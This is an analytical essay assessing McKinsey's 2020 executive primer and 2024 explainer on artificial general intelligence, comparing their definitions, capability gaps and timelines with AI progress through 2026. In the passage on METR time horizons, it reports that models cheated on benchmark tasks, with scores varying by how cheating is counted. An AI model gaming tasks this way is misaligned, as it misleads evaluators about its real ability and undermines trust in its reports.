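# McKinsey's writings on artificial general intelligence, from the 2020 executive primer onward

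## What has McKinsey published on AGI, and what does it tell executives?

McKinsey & Company is a management consulting firm that advises large companies and governments around the world. It also publishes research and advice for executives, much of it now about artificial intelligence (AI), and sells AI consulting through its QuantumBlack division.

Two McKinsey publications deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the all-round abilities of a human mind. *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* (Berruti, Nel and Whiteman, April 2020) was written to give business leaders an account of the path to human-level AI, indicators for measuring progress along it, and a list of actions to take in the meantime. Federico Berruti and Rob Whiteman were McKinsey partners, and Pieter Nel was a former member of the firm. The primer came from the Operations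 Practice, which advises clients on running their businesses day to day.

The second text, McKinsey's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024), came out in March of that year, after ChatGPT had led company boards to discuss generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request). It has no named author and belongs to a series of question-and-answer explainers for general readers. An earlier explainer in the series, McKinsey's *What is AI?* (2023), covers machine learning and generative AI but has no section on AGI. McKinsey filled that gap by reworking the 2020 primer.

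### Definitions

Berruti and colleagues define AGI as AI "as capable of learning intellectual tasks as humans are". This definition is about the ability to learn, so a system that knew no tax law would still count if it could learn it as well as a person. But they depart from the definition when they list what AGI must master, because they include fine motor skills and finding one's way through a building, which are not intellectual tasks.

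The 2024 explainer defines AGI as AI "with capabilities that rival those of a human". McKinsey now lists learning alongside reasoning, perception and language comprehension, and adds emotional abilities such as empathy. It also says that, depending on the definition, AGI might even consciously grasp the meaning of what it does. This is a much higher bar than the 2020 definition, and because there is no agreed test for consciousness, people could argue indefinitely about whether a system that met the 2020 definition also met the 2024 one.

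McKinsey's explainer also returns to the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The explainer says that AI with abilities indistinguishable from a human's will have passed the test. That may be true, but a machine could also pass for human in conversation and still lack many human abilities. Berruti and colleagues had set the test aside in favour of four measures from child development, which the explainer omits.

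The primer also defines narrow AI and superintelligence. Narrow AI applies AI techniques to one specific, well-defined problem, such as spotting credit-card fraud or answering questions about a phone bill. The primer uses superintelligence to mean AGI systems that could rapidly design more capable systems, which would evolve in turn until their abilities far exceeded any human's. This definition conflates a level of ability with one way of reaching it, recursive self-improvement, though AI could in principle far surpass people without having designed itself.

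The explainer defines neither term. It contrasts "AI" with "AGI" and places ChatGPT in the first category, as a very good "prediction machine". Dropping "narrow AI" spared McKinsey from having to apply the term to a program that writes both computer code and sonnets. Such a program is hardly confined to one well-defined problem, but the firm did not want to call it AGI. The idea of superintelligence appears only as the stuff of "sci-fi fantasies".

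### The primer's argument

Berruti and colleagues say that many of the most respected researchers do not think AGI is close, though news coverage might suggest it is. They begin with that coverage, in which Silicon Valley figures and famous scientists warn that AGI would seriously threaten civilisation, often alongside pictures of unsettling humanoid robots. For the opposing view, they rely mainly on Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of iRobot. They also cite the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun. LeCun objected that AGI "is not a 'thing'".

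Berruti and colleagues argue that executives should still pay attention, because other academics see at least some chance of human-level AI within ten years and even a small chance matters when the consequences could be so large. This is an expected-value argument, which multiplies the probability of an event by the size of its effects. The argument is sound but incomplete, because they discuss the probability without describing the effects. They write that the disruptive effects of AGI "cannot be understated" (presumably they mean overstated) and leave the details to the many other writings on the subject. The one sum of money they give, $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion a year, is their colleagues' estimate of the potential value of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, in narrow uses. An executive would need to know the size of AGI's effects to decide whether a small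 chance of it calls for a reading list or a new corporate strategy.

The primer says it is critical for business leaders to identify the researchers working in what LeCun called the sweet spot, a "thin domain of research" that aims at human-level intelligence but stays grounded in science and engineering. Its history of the field and list of unsolved problems are meant to help, but it is hard to see how, because the primer gives no test for telling a grounded researcher from a speculative one. It also names neither OpenAI nor DeepMind, the two best-known companies then pursuing AGI, even though it describes OpenAI's robot hand and cites Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind. The closest it comes is a rather cool remark about "a few research teams" with an "almost proprietary interest" in human-level intelligence.

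The last part of the argument concerns what could speed things up, and here the authors have an actual model. Deep learning took off, they explain, when three ingredients came together:

- an algorithm, backpropagation, which adjusts a neural network's connections to reduce its errors and which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published in 1986
- very large data sets
- graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel

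Twenty-six years passed between the 1986 paper and the use of the method at scale, so an executive who wants to spot the next jump should watch algorithms, computing and data.

This scheme has aged well, but the primer's candidates within it have not. For algorithms, it suggests Hinton's "capsule networks", robots that learn through a human-like body, and systems that start with built-in knowledge, like a fawn that can stand within ten minutes of birth. For computing, it recommends watching quantum computers closely, though by its estimate suitable machines might not arrive until 2035 or later. It correctly predicts that 5G mobile networks are unlikely to supply much new training data. But it does not mention the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Transformers, trained on far more text with far more GPUs, produced ChatGPT and most of what followed.

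### The historical sidebar

A two-page sidebar to the primer covers the history of the field, starting with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College for which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy wanted computers to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and Berruti and colleagues fairly remark that this was essentially what people now call AGI. The field's successes, however, came in narrow AI.

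They then list four past attempts at AGI, taken from Brooks. Symbolic AI, which dates from 1956, encodes knowledge as symbols and relationships. Given that a German shepherd is a dog, dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, a program can derive that a German shepherd is warm-blooded. But people must supply the facts. Cyc, one such project, began in 1984 and had collected 25 million assertions by 2017. Neural networks learn from data instead, and have gone in and out of favor since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed the artificial neuron in 1943. The most recent revival began in 2012, when Hinton and two students obtained striking results in the ImageNet image-recognition competition.

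The other two approaches come from robotics. Traditional robotics, dating from 1968, used early computer vision to let machines work out the geometry of objects and move blocks. Its main legacy is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot maps its surroundings while working out its own position on the map. Behaviour-based robotics, dating from 1985, was inspired by insects, which get around well with very few neurons. A behaviour-based robot reacts directly to the world through several simple behaviours, and the physical situation helps settle conflicts between them.

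This is serviceable as a quick tour, but it contains several errors. The clearest is the statement that work on SLAM "has evolved into behavior-based robotics, commonly referred to as haptic technology". Haptic technology is a different field, which reproduces the sense of touch for a human user, for instance through a vibrating game controller. The next paragraph, on insects and conflicting commands, doesn't describe haptics either. An executive who searched for behaviour-based robotics under "haptics" would find the wrong suppliers.

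The 2020 executive primer also gets Turing's forecast backwards. According to the primer, Turing expected a computer in the year 2000 to have a 70 percent chance of fooling a person. In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, which gives the machine at least a 30 percent chance of fooling someone.

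In a third slip, Berruti and colleagues say that *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, showed mathematically that neural networks could perform only very basic tasks. The book's central proofs apply to simple networks with one layer of trainable connections. Networks with more layers don't have those limits, which is why a method for training them mattered so much in 1986.

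Brooks's list may also be unbalanced. Brooks pioneered behaviour-based robotics, and robotics fills two of the four places. The list omits reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, although the primer's own example of a dexterous robot hand depended on it.

### From the primer to the explainer

The 2024 explainer leaves out the primer's sidebar and the errors in it, but most of its content can be traced to the primer. McKinsey lists the primer among the articles it drew on, links to it several times, and names Berruti among eleven colleagues whom readers can contact about AGI. The topics come in nearly the same order: how near AGI is, which abilities are missing, which advances could hasten it, and what executives can do. The explainer also reuses many of the primer's examples, including the stop sign with tape on it, the blown light bulb and the newborn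 fawn.

In 2020, McKinsey wrote that "many of the most respected researchers" thought AGI was decades off. In its 2024 explainer, it broadened this to "most researchers and academics" without citing a survey. It also dropped any mention of the academics who saw a chance of AGI within ten years, which had been the 2020 primer's main reason for paying attention. McKinsey's case for action in the explainer is instead that AGI is at least decades away but ordinary AI is "advancing extremely quickly".

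The new material is mostly about generative AI and robots. McKinsey adds passages on virtual-reality headsets, on the brain implant that Neuralink carried out in January 2024, and on types of robot, including Phoenix, a humanoid that Sanctuary AI launched in 2023. The discussion of algorithms includes large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but only as a component that helps robots handle language. McKinsey does not ask whether these models might be the algorithmic advance it had told executives to watch for in the primer. It even keeps the primer's suggestion that the success of deep learning may have drawn researchers away from more fundamental work. That worry was defensible in April 2020, but by 2024 it needed a supporting argument, which McKinsey does not give in the explainer.

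Shortening the text also damaged some explanations. Berruti and colleagues correctly wrote that GPUs made deep learning practical because they perform backpropagation's calculations in parallel. The explainer instead cites their efficiency with "visual data", which GPUs were first designed to process but which isn't why they are good at training a language model. The primer also separates the hypothesis that a mind may need a human-like body to develop as ours does from the practical point that a human-shaped robot can use existing doorknobs and stairs. The explainer gives the practical point as the reason for the hypothesis.

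### The recommendations

Each text ends with seven recommendations. Four of the primer's carry over, three disappear, and three new ones take their place.

| Primer, 2020 | Explainer, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Stay closely informed about AGI | Kept, now "AI and AGI" |
| Tailor environments to enable narrow AI now | Dropped |
| Invest in "human in the loop" technology | Kept, with added stress on training staff |
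| Democratise technology beyond the IT department | Dropped |
| Organise workers for new economies of scale and skill | Kept |
| Place small bets to preserve strategic options | Kept, for areas exposed to "AI" and no longer "AGI" |
| Explore open innovation with other organisations | Dropped |
| (none) | Invest in AI now |
| (none) | Consider ethical and security implications |
| (none) | Build a foundation of data, talent and capabilities |

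Much of the primer's list would make sense even if AGI never came. Its advice on narrow AI is to simplify processes, restructure physical spaces and turn paper records into structured data, all of which a company might do for other reasons. It also recommends letting workers move between projects as the work requires, which McKinsey calls a "flow-to-the-work" model. This is a strength, since a firm that follows the advice loses little if the forecasts are wrong, but it also makes the primer less about AGI than its title suggests. The advice most specific to AGI is to make small bets by buying stakes in technology companies with ambitious AI research in the firm's own industry, as a hedge against developments that could threaten its business.

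The explainer also adds a different sort of advice, "Invest in AI now". The primer had urged executives not to wait for AGI too, but it told them what to prepare. To support the new item, McKinsey quotes a senior partner, Nicolai Müller, who argues that doing nothing costs too much because "everybody has this at the top of their agenda". This gives executives a reason to fear being left out, but no evidence that the investment pays. McKinsey also has AI services to sell, and the explainer directs readers to QuantumBlack three times. In the first recommendation, Berruti and colleagues had asked executives to look especially for signs that AGI was "advancing more rapidly than expected", a phrase the explainer omits.

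### Since 2024

*An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* was still online in September 2026 with its 2020 wording. McKinsey had a copy of the explainer on its main site in June 2026 and another on its German careers site in August. Both copies still described the generative AI breakthroughs of "the past year or so" and placed AGI decades away, with no note of any revision.

A search found no later McKinsey article on AGI or superintelligence. McKinsey's reading list *10 books, one big question* (2026) recommends other people's books on both subjects. The firm's own recent writing on AI is largely about costs, returns and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the latest edition of McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations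 with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

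## Which abilities did McKinsey say AI lacked, and does it still lack them?

McKinsey supported its view that AGI was far off by listing things AI could not yet do. Berruti and colleagues name seven capabilities that a true AGI must master and give everyday examples of them. The table compares those examples with the state of AI in late 2026.

| Capability | Example in the primer | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
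| Sensory perception | Seeing that a stop sign with tape on it is still a red stop sign | Partly closed |
| Fine motor skills | Taking a set of keys out of a pocket | Open |
| Natural language understanding | Following context over several sentences | Closed |
| Problem solving | Noticing a blown light bulb, then replacing it or calling for a repair | Closed for well-specified problems, open where judgment matters |
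| Navigation | Finding a way through unfamiliar space with "no human priming" | Partly closed |
| Creativity | Understanding and improving its own code | Partly closed |
| Social and emotional engagement | Reading emotion in a face or a tone of voice | Partly closed, and partly too vague to test |

McKinsey listed eight capabilities in the explainer by splitting perception into sight and hearing. It also used some different examples, which changed the standard AI had to meet. It replaced the keys in the pocket with braiding hair and operating on a loved one, though most people can't perform surgery.

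### Language and problem solving

AI's language ability has changed the most. In 2020 Berruti and colleagues cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's observation that translation software had no grasp of context from one sentence to the next, something toddlers manage easily. They also warned that people could mistake a narrow program that passed an entrance exam for a human-level intelligence. That was a fair warning about programs built for a single exam. But Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) write in *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) report, that AI models can match human performance in school and university exams across multiple subjects. A general-purpose model can sit all of those exams and then discuss the answers, so its results can no longer be explained as those of a narrow program.

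By 2024 McKinsey objected instead that language models "lack true understanding" and rely on statistical patterns. It did not name a task that a system without true understanding would fail, so no result could show that language models had gained it.

The light bulb example involves both thinking and fine motor skill. For the thinking, Berruti and colleagues said a robot would need either common sense or the ability to simulate what might happen, and that no known system had either. A current AI model with a camera can recognise a dead bulb and message an electrician, while screwing in a new one takes that motor skill.

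ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests this almost directly. The games have no instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and work out the rules. Humans can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan its moves, which is very close to the simulation ability the primer described.

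The higher of those two scores is probably the fairer comparison with a human, because people don't forget their train of thought after every move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump in score for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it could retain its reasoning and compress long histories. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the adapter by December.

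ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The primer's definition is much the same and is also based on learning. Small puzzle games cover only a small part of "any skill", but AI has closed the 2020 gap in that part.

For longer work, the best-known measure is the time horizon, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. METR describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, mostly by paying people to attempt it. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI spends on it.

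In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the measure to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week takes between five and six doublings, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

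The exact time horizons are less reliable than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The estimates also depend on how METR counts cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's three results as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

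A 50 percent success rate is also rather low for delegating work without supervision. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 3 hours at an 80 percent success rate, compared with 17 hours at 50 percent.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs are messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on real research work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

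Judgment seems to be AI's weak point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

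### Creativity

Berruti and colleagues mention machines that draw and compose, but oddly, their main test of creativity is whether an AI system could understand the code that people wrote for it and find new ways to improve it. McKinsey kept this test in 2024 and added that ChatGPT could write a sonnet but was "not yet ready to rival human-level creativity".

Evidence soon contradicted McKinsey on poems. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked non-expert readers to tell poems by famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations. The readers were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and tended to rate the imitations higher. But imitating Emily Dickinson is easier than being the first to write like her, so this doesn't make ChatGPT a great poet. Mathematics is a better test of originality, because a proof of an open conjecture cannot be a copy. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle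 double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. It states that if no single broken link would split a network, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice.

AI now also contributes to its own development, which was the primer's main test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People still direct the research, but models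 that speed up the building of their successors are a good part of the way to what McKinsey classed as "sci-fi fantasies" in 2024.

### Perception and navigation

Berruti and colleagues present the stop sign as a case of poor colour consistency, in which a vision system loses track of the sign's redness. But the best-known experiment of this kind used an adversarial attack, an input crafted to exploit a model's weaknesses. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) calculated a pattern of black and white stickers that made a particular image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The stickers would not fool a person, so the experiment did show a gap between human and machine vision, and researchers can still find images that fool modern vision models. However, the experiment is weak evidence of how well those models recognise ordinary stop signs.

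McKinsey also said in 2020 that computer vision was largely incapable of extracting depth from a still image. This was already doubtful, because David Eigen and colleagues had published a neural network for the task in 2014. Apple's Depth Pro, released in 2024, produces a detailed depth map from a single photograph in under a second.

For hearing, the 2020 primer gave the example of a person on the phone who can picture where the caller is standing from the background noise. The 2024 explainer replaced this with telling whether a speaker is behind you or to your right, which is much easier for a machine. Amazon's Echo speaker had used several microphones to detect the direction of a voice since 2014. McKinsey also said more broadly that AI struggles to interpret sound "as well as a human," but without specifying a task, so it is hard to say whether this is still true.

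Driverless taxis are the most visible evidence of progress in navigation. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, said in April 2025 that it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in the United States with nobody at the wheel. Berruti and colleagues had said five years earlier that robust navigation without human priming was years away, which fits that timing. But Waymo maps an area in detail before opening a service there, so its cars still rely on a good deal of priming. They don't show that a robot could enter an unfamiliar house and find the kitchen.

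### Hands and feelings

McKinsey's list has held up best on dexterity. Both texts cite the robot hand that OpenAI trained to handle a Rubik's Cube in 2019. A conventional algorithm chose which face to turn, while a neural network moved the fingers. The hand finished the hardest scrambles only about 20 percent of the time. The explainer omits that success rate but reports that the hand took under four minutes and kept working when researchers prodded it with a stuffed giraffe.

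Yee and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that most physical work still required fine motor skills, dexterity and awareness of surroundings that technology could not reliably replicate. They said robots had yet to master grasping delicate objects and handling surgical instruments. Most humanoid robots also run for only two to four hours per charge.

McKinsey estimates that existing technology could in theory automate a larger share of nonphysical work than of physical work. Work that needs no physical ability takes up 65 percent of US working hours, and AI agents could do about two-thirds of it, or 44 percent of all hours. Physical work takes up the other 35 percent, and robots could do a little over a third of it, or 13 percent of all hours. Even that lower share may overstate what robots can do, because the estimates include technology that has worked only in a lab.

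McKinsey wrote in its 2020 primer that most factory robots could only repeat scripted movements in controlled settings. Robots have since improved. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot model, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it was slow and made mistakes.

The item on social and emotional engagement mixes recognising an emotion with feeling one. To test recognition, Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what someone in a described situation probably feels or should do next. The models averaged 81 percent and the human comparison groups 56 percent. The questions were written, so the results do not show that a model can read a pupil's face as a lesson goes wrong. Yee and colleagues give a very similar example to explain why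 they consider work that relies heavily on social and emotional skills largely beyond automation. They add that pupils and patients often prefer a human, which is a separate matter from what AI is able to do.

McKinsey also describes AI that is "capable of empathy" as a distant prospect. Empathy can mean responding suitably to distress, which people can test for, but nobody knows how to test for empathy in the sense of sharing the feeling.

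### Four children

Berruti and colleagues take four measures of progress from Brooks, each describing what a child can do at a certain age. These measures are more useful than the seven capabilities because they are more concrete.

The first ability is the object recognition of a two-year-old. A child who has only sat on white chairs can tell that a black chair, a three-legged stool or a pile of books can also be used as a seat. A current model that accepts images can identify any of these as a possible seat from a photograph.

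The second ability is using language as well as a four-year-old, who can follow a conversation over many turns, notice when it has ended or someone new has joined, and understand whispering, lying and jokes. AI models can do most of this in text. Spoken conversation among several people is harder, because the system must also work out who is talking to whom.

The six-year-old Brooks describes can get dressed, probably tie shoelaces, and handle animals and younger siblings. In 2024, Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed system tied a shoelace with two robot arms on a table, after training on thousands of human demonstrations. Parents would not yet trust any robot to handle a younger sibling.

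The last is the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who can explain their own beliefs and intentions and infer other people's. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on tests of this ability. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at spotting false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising social blunders. Judging by these tests, this measure was largely met within about four years, though Berruti and colleagues had thought some of the four measures were likely decades away.

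McKinsey also predicted, more cautiously, that a simple domestic robot to help an elderly person could plausibly be available within ten years, "even if controlled by a remote human pilot at the beginning". This prediction has held up well. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. A 1X employee can steer NEO remotely through chores it has not learned.

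### The Turing test

In March 2024 McKinsey wrote that no AI tool had passed the Turing test. The claim was defensible then but needed revising within about a year.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran the test in Turing's three-party form and published the results in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge spent five minutes exchanging text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Judges who cannot tell the two apart should pick the machine about half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. They picked Meta's LLaMa 3.1, given the same instructions, 56 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time, so they were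 not just guessing.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human only 36 percent of the time. Turing proposed to test whether a machine could act human, so using a persona is consistent with his test, though critics could call it a trick.

Turing predicted that a machine would fool the average judge at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes, a lower bar than an even split. Berruti and colleagues mistakenly gave his figure as 70 percent. GPT-4.5 with its persona exceeded both figures.

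Berruti and colleagues were right to prefer Brooks's measures to the Turing test, because a five-minute chat reveals little about whether a machine can take keys out of a pocket or complete a week-long project. McKinsey's explainer later returned to the test as a sign of how far AI had to go. A machine then passed it, but that did not settle whether AGI had arrived.

### Where McKinsey looked for progress

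The primer's omission of the transformer looks worse because of the timing. In January 2020, three months before the primer came out, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell smoothly as they added computing power, in roughly this relation:

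loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The trend held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could predict the benefit of a much larger model before paying for it. In May 2020, a month after the primer, OpenAI published GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 the year before, and could learn many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

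Berruti and colleagues left language models out of the primer, although GPT-2 had been in the news since February 2019. They could not have known about GPT-3, and few consultants were reading papers on scaling in early 2020. But they also wrote that more computing power would have to come with "unique algorithmic advances" before any further exponential growth toward AGI. Such an advance, the transformer, had already been published in 2017, and it mostly needed to be scaled up.

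McKinsey's other candidates did little for language and reasoning. Quantum computers played no part in training today's leading models. The training data came largely from text already on the web, and later from the models' own attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning suits coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why models are better at both than at judgment. Neither McKinsey text discusses a model's own attempts as a source of training data.

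It is harder to judge whether AI still lacks built-in knowledge. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, whom the primer quotes, wanted researchers to work out which kinds of knowledge a system should have before it starts to learn. Language models instead acquired broad knowledge by predicting text. Like the primer's newborn fawn, a trained model starts a new task with a good deal of knowledge already in place, but nobody had to decide in advance what that knowledge should be.

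The primer's case is much stronger for physical skills. The web has a vast amount of text but no comparable record of how hard fingers press when they button a shirt. Brooks makes this argument in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, he writes, and he expects robots that learn mainly from videos of people to miss most of what makes hands skilful. If he is right, robots will have to gather much of their experience through their own bodies. The primer proposed a way to do this, which was to put robots among people to collect data.

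But the leading robot models also build on earlier training. Physical Intelligence started π0.5 from a model already trained on images and text, then added data from robots. The robot gets its general knowledge from the language-model approach that the primer overlooked, and it learns how to move from physical experience. It is still unclear how much of that experience a robot needs before it can be trusted to work unsupervised.

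## When did McKinsey expect human-level AI, and on what evidence?

McKinsey has never published its own calculation of when AGI will arrive. In both texts it relied on what AI researchers had said, and by 2024 the only one it still named on timing was Rodney Brooks. The McKinsey Global Institute instead calculates when machines could do the tasks in people's jobs and when employers will use them to do so.

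### The forecasts in the primer

Berruti and colleagues cite four researchers on when AGI might arrive. Rodney Brooks predicted that it would not arrive until 2300. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis had said it was nowhere close, and the primer gives no year for either. In a 2017 talk, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimated a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2040, and a 10 percent chance that it would never happen.

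Sutton's forecast is the most useful of these because it shows how unsure he was. His one-in-four estimate for AGI within ten years is also larger than the "small probability" that the primer argues is enough to justify paying attention. A board that believed him would have had reason to do much more than stay informed and place small bets.

### Brooks and the year 2300

Both McKinsey texts give the year 2300 without explaining where it came from. Brooks gave the background in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), a post on his website. The writer Martin Ford had collected dates from 18 people in AI for a book of interviews, and Brooks had answered 2200. He later wished he had said 2300, and by 2019 he was using that year in his talks. The 18 answers averaged 2099, or about 2093 without Brooks's.

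Brooks seems to have been serious about the 2300 date. He told a commenter that the post's title was an attempt at irony, but he was talking about the word "delayed", not the date. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he also describes himself as the usual outlier in such surveys and says he doesn't think he is wrong. Still, he added a century without citing new evidence, so he probably meant 2300 more as "a very long time" than as a particular year.

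The post's argument supports a much earlier date than 2300. Brooks reasons that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive a car, so AGI cannot come before cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, expected such cars to take 30 to 50 years, which would put AGI no earlier than about 2049 to 2069. Brooks thought this was a very low bound, but the post doesn't explain why the date should be as late as 2300.

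Even that bound is doubtful, because Urmson may have been forecasting how long driverless cars would take to spread, which doesn't limit when a machine could first drive or think as well as a person. A commenter quoted an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a phase-in over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant full autonomy was 30 to 50 years away.

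In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks separates the time scales of research, hype, deployment at scale and the reshaping of the economy, and blames many bad predictions on people who confuse them.

His 2019 post also mentions several earlier forecasts. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029. In a survey at a 2018 conference on the subject, 37 percent of respondents expected it within five to ten years. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, gave a date of around 2050. McKinsey quoted the latest date in the post and repeated it four years later.

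### What the researchers have said since

When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In August 2025 he called five to 20 years a reasonable bet. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50 percent, by which he meant a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human.

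Sutton's current view on timing is harder to determine. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that large language models are a dead end because they imitate people and do not learn from their own experience. That view concerns how to reach AGI and is compatible with the odds he gave in 2017.

Brooks has changed his position the least. In 2018 he predicted that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would not appear before 2048, and he still lists that prediction as open. In his mid-2026 posts he points out that Waymo's driverless taxis depend on remote staff when they get stuck. He also argues that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

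When McKinsey rewrote the primer in 2024, it dropped Hinton, Hassabis and Sutton, leaving Brooks, a self-described outlier, as the only forecaster it named. Hinton had reversed his position ten months earlier. McKinsey may have made the cuts simply to shorten the text.

### "Decades away, at the very least"

The primer's wording is cautious and does not rule out an early arrival. Its subtitle says only that human-like AGI "may not be imminent", and its last paragraph says that AGI "may not be ready this decade or even this century".

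The 2024 explainer is less consistent. McKinsey calls the timing "uncertain" but also writes that AGI is "still decades away, at the very least". Taken literally, this rules out AGI before about 2044.

In January 2024, two months before the explainer, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, provided that science continued without major disruption.

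McKinsey's claim that most researchers thought AGI was decades away fits the 2047 figure reasonably well, but its qualifier "at the very least" does not. The survey's curve would be close to 50 percent by 2044, so the researchers thought there was nearly an even chance of AGI by then, which McKinsey had ruled out. The 50 percent date had also moved quickly, from 2060 in a similar 2022 survey to 2047.

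These answers depend heavily on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of every occupation, instead of every task, the 50 percent date moved to 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents did not have a firm forecast. McKinsey could have cited this as a reason to doubt any date, including its own.

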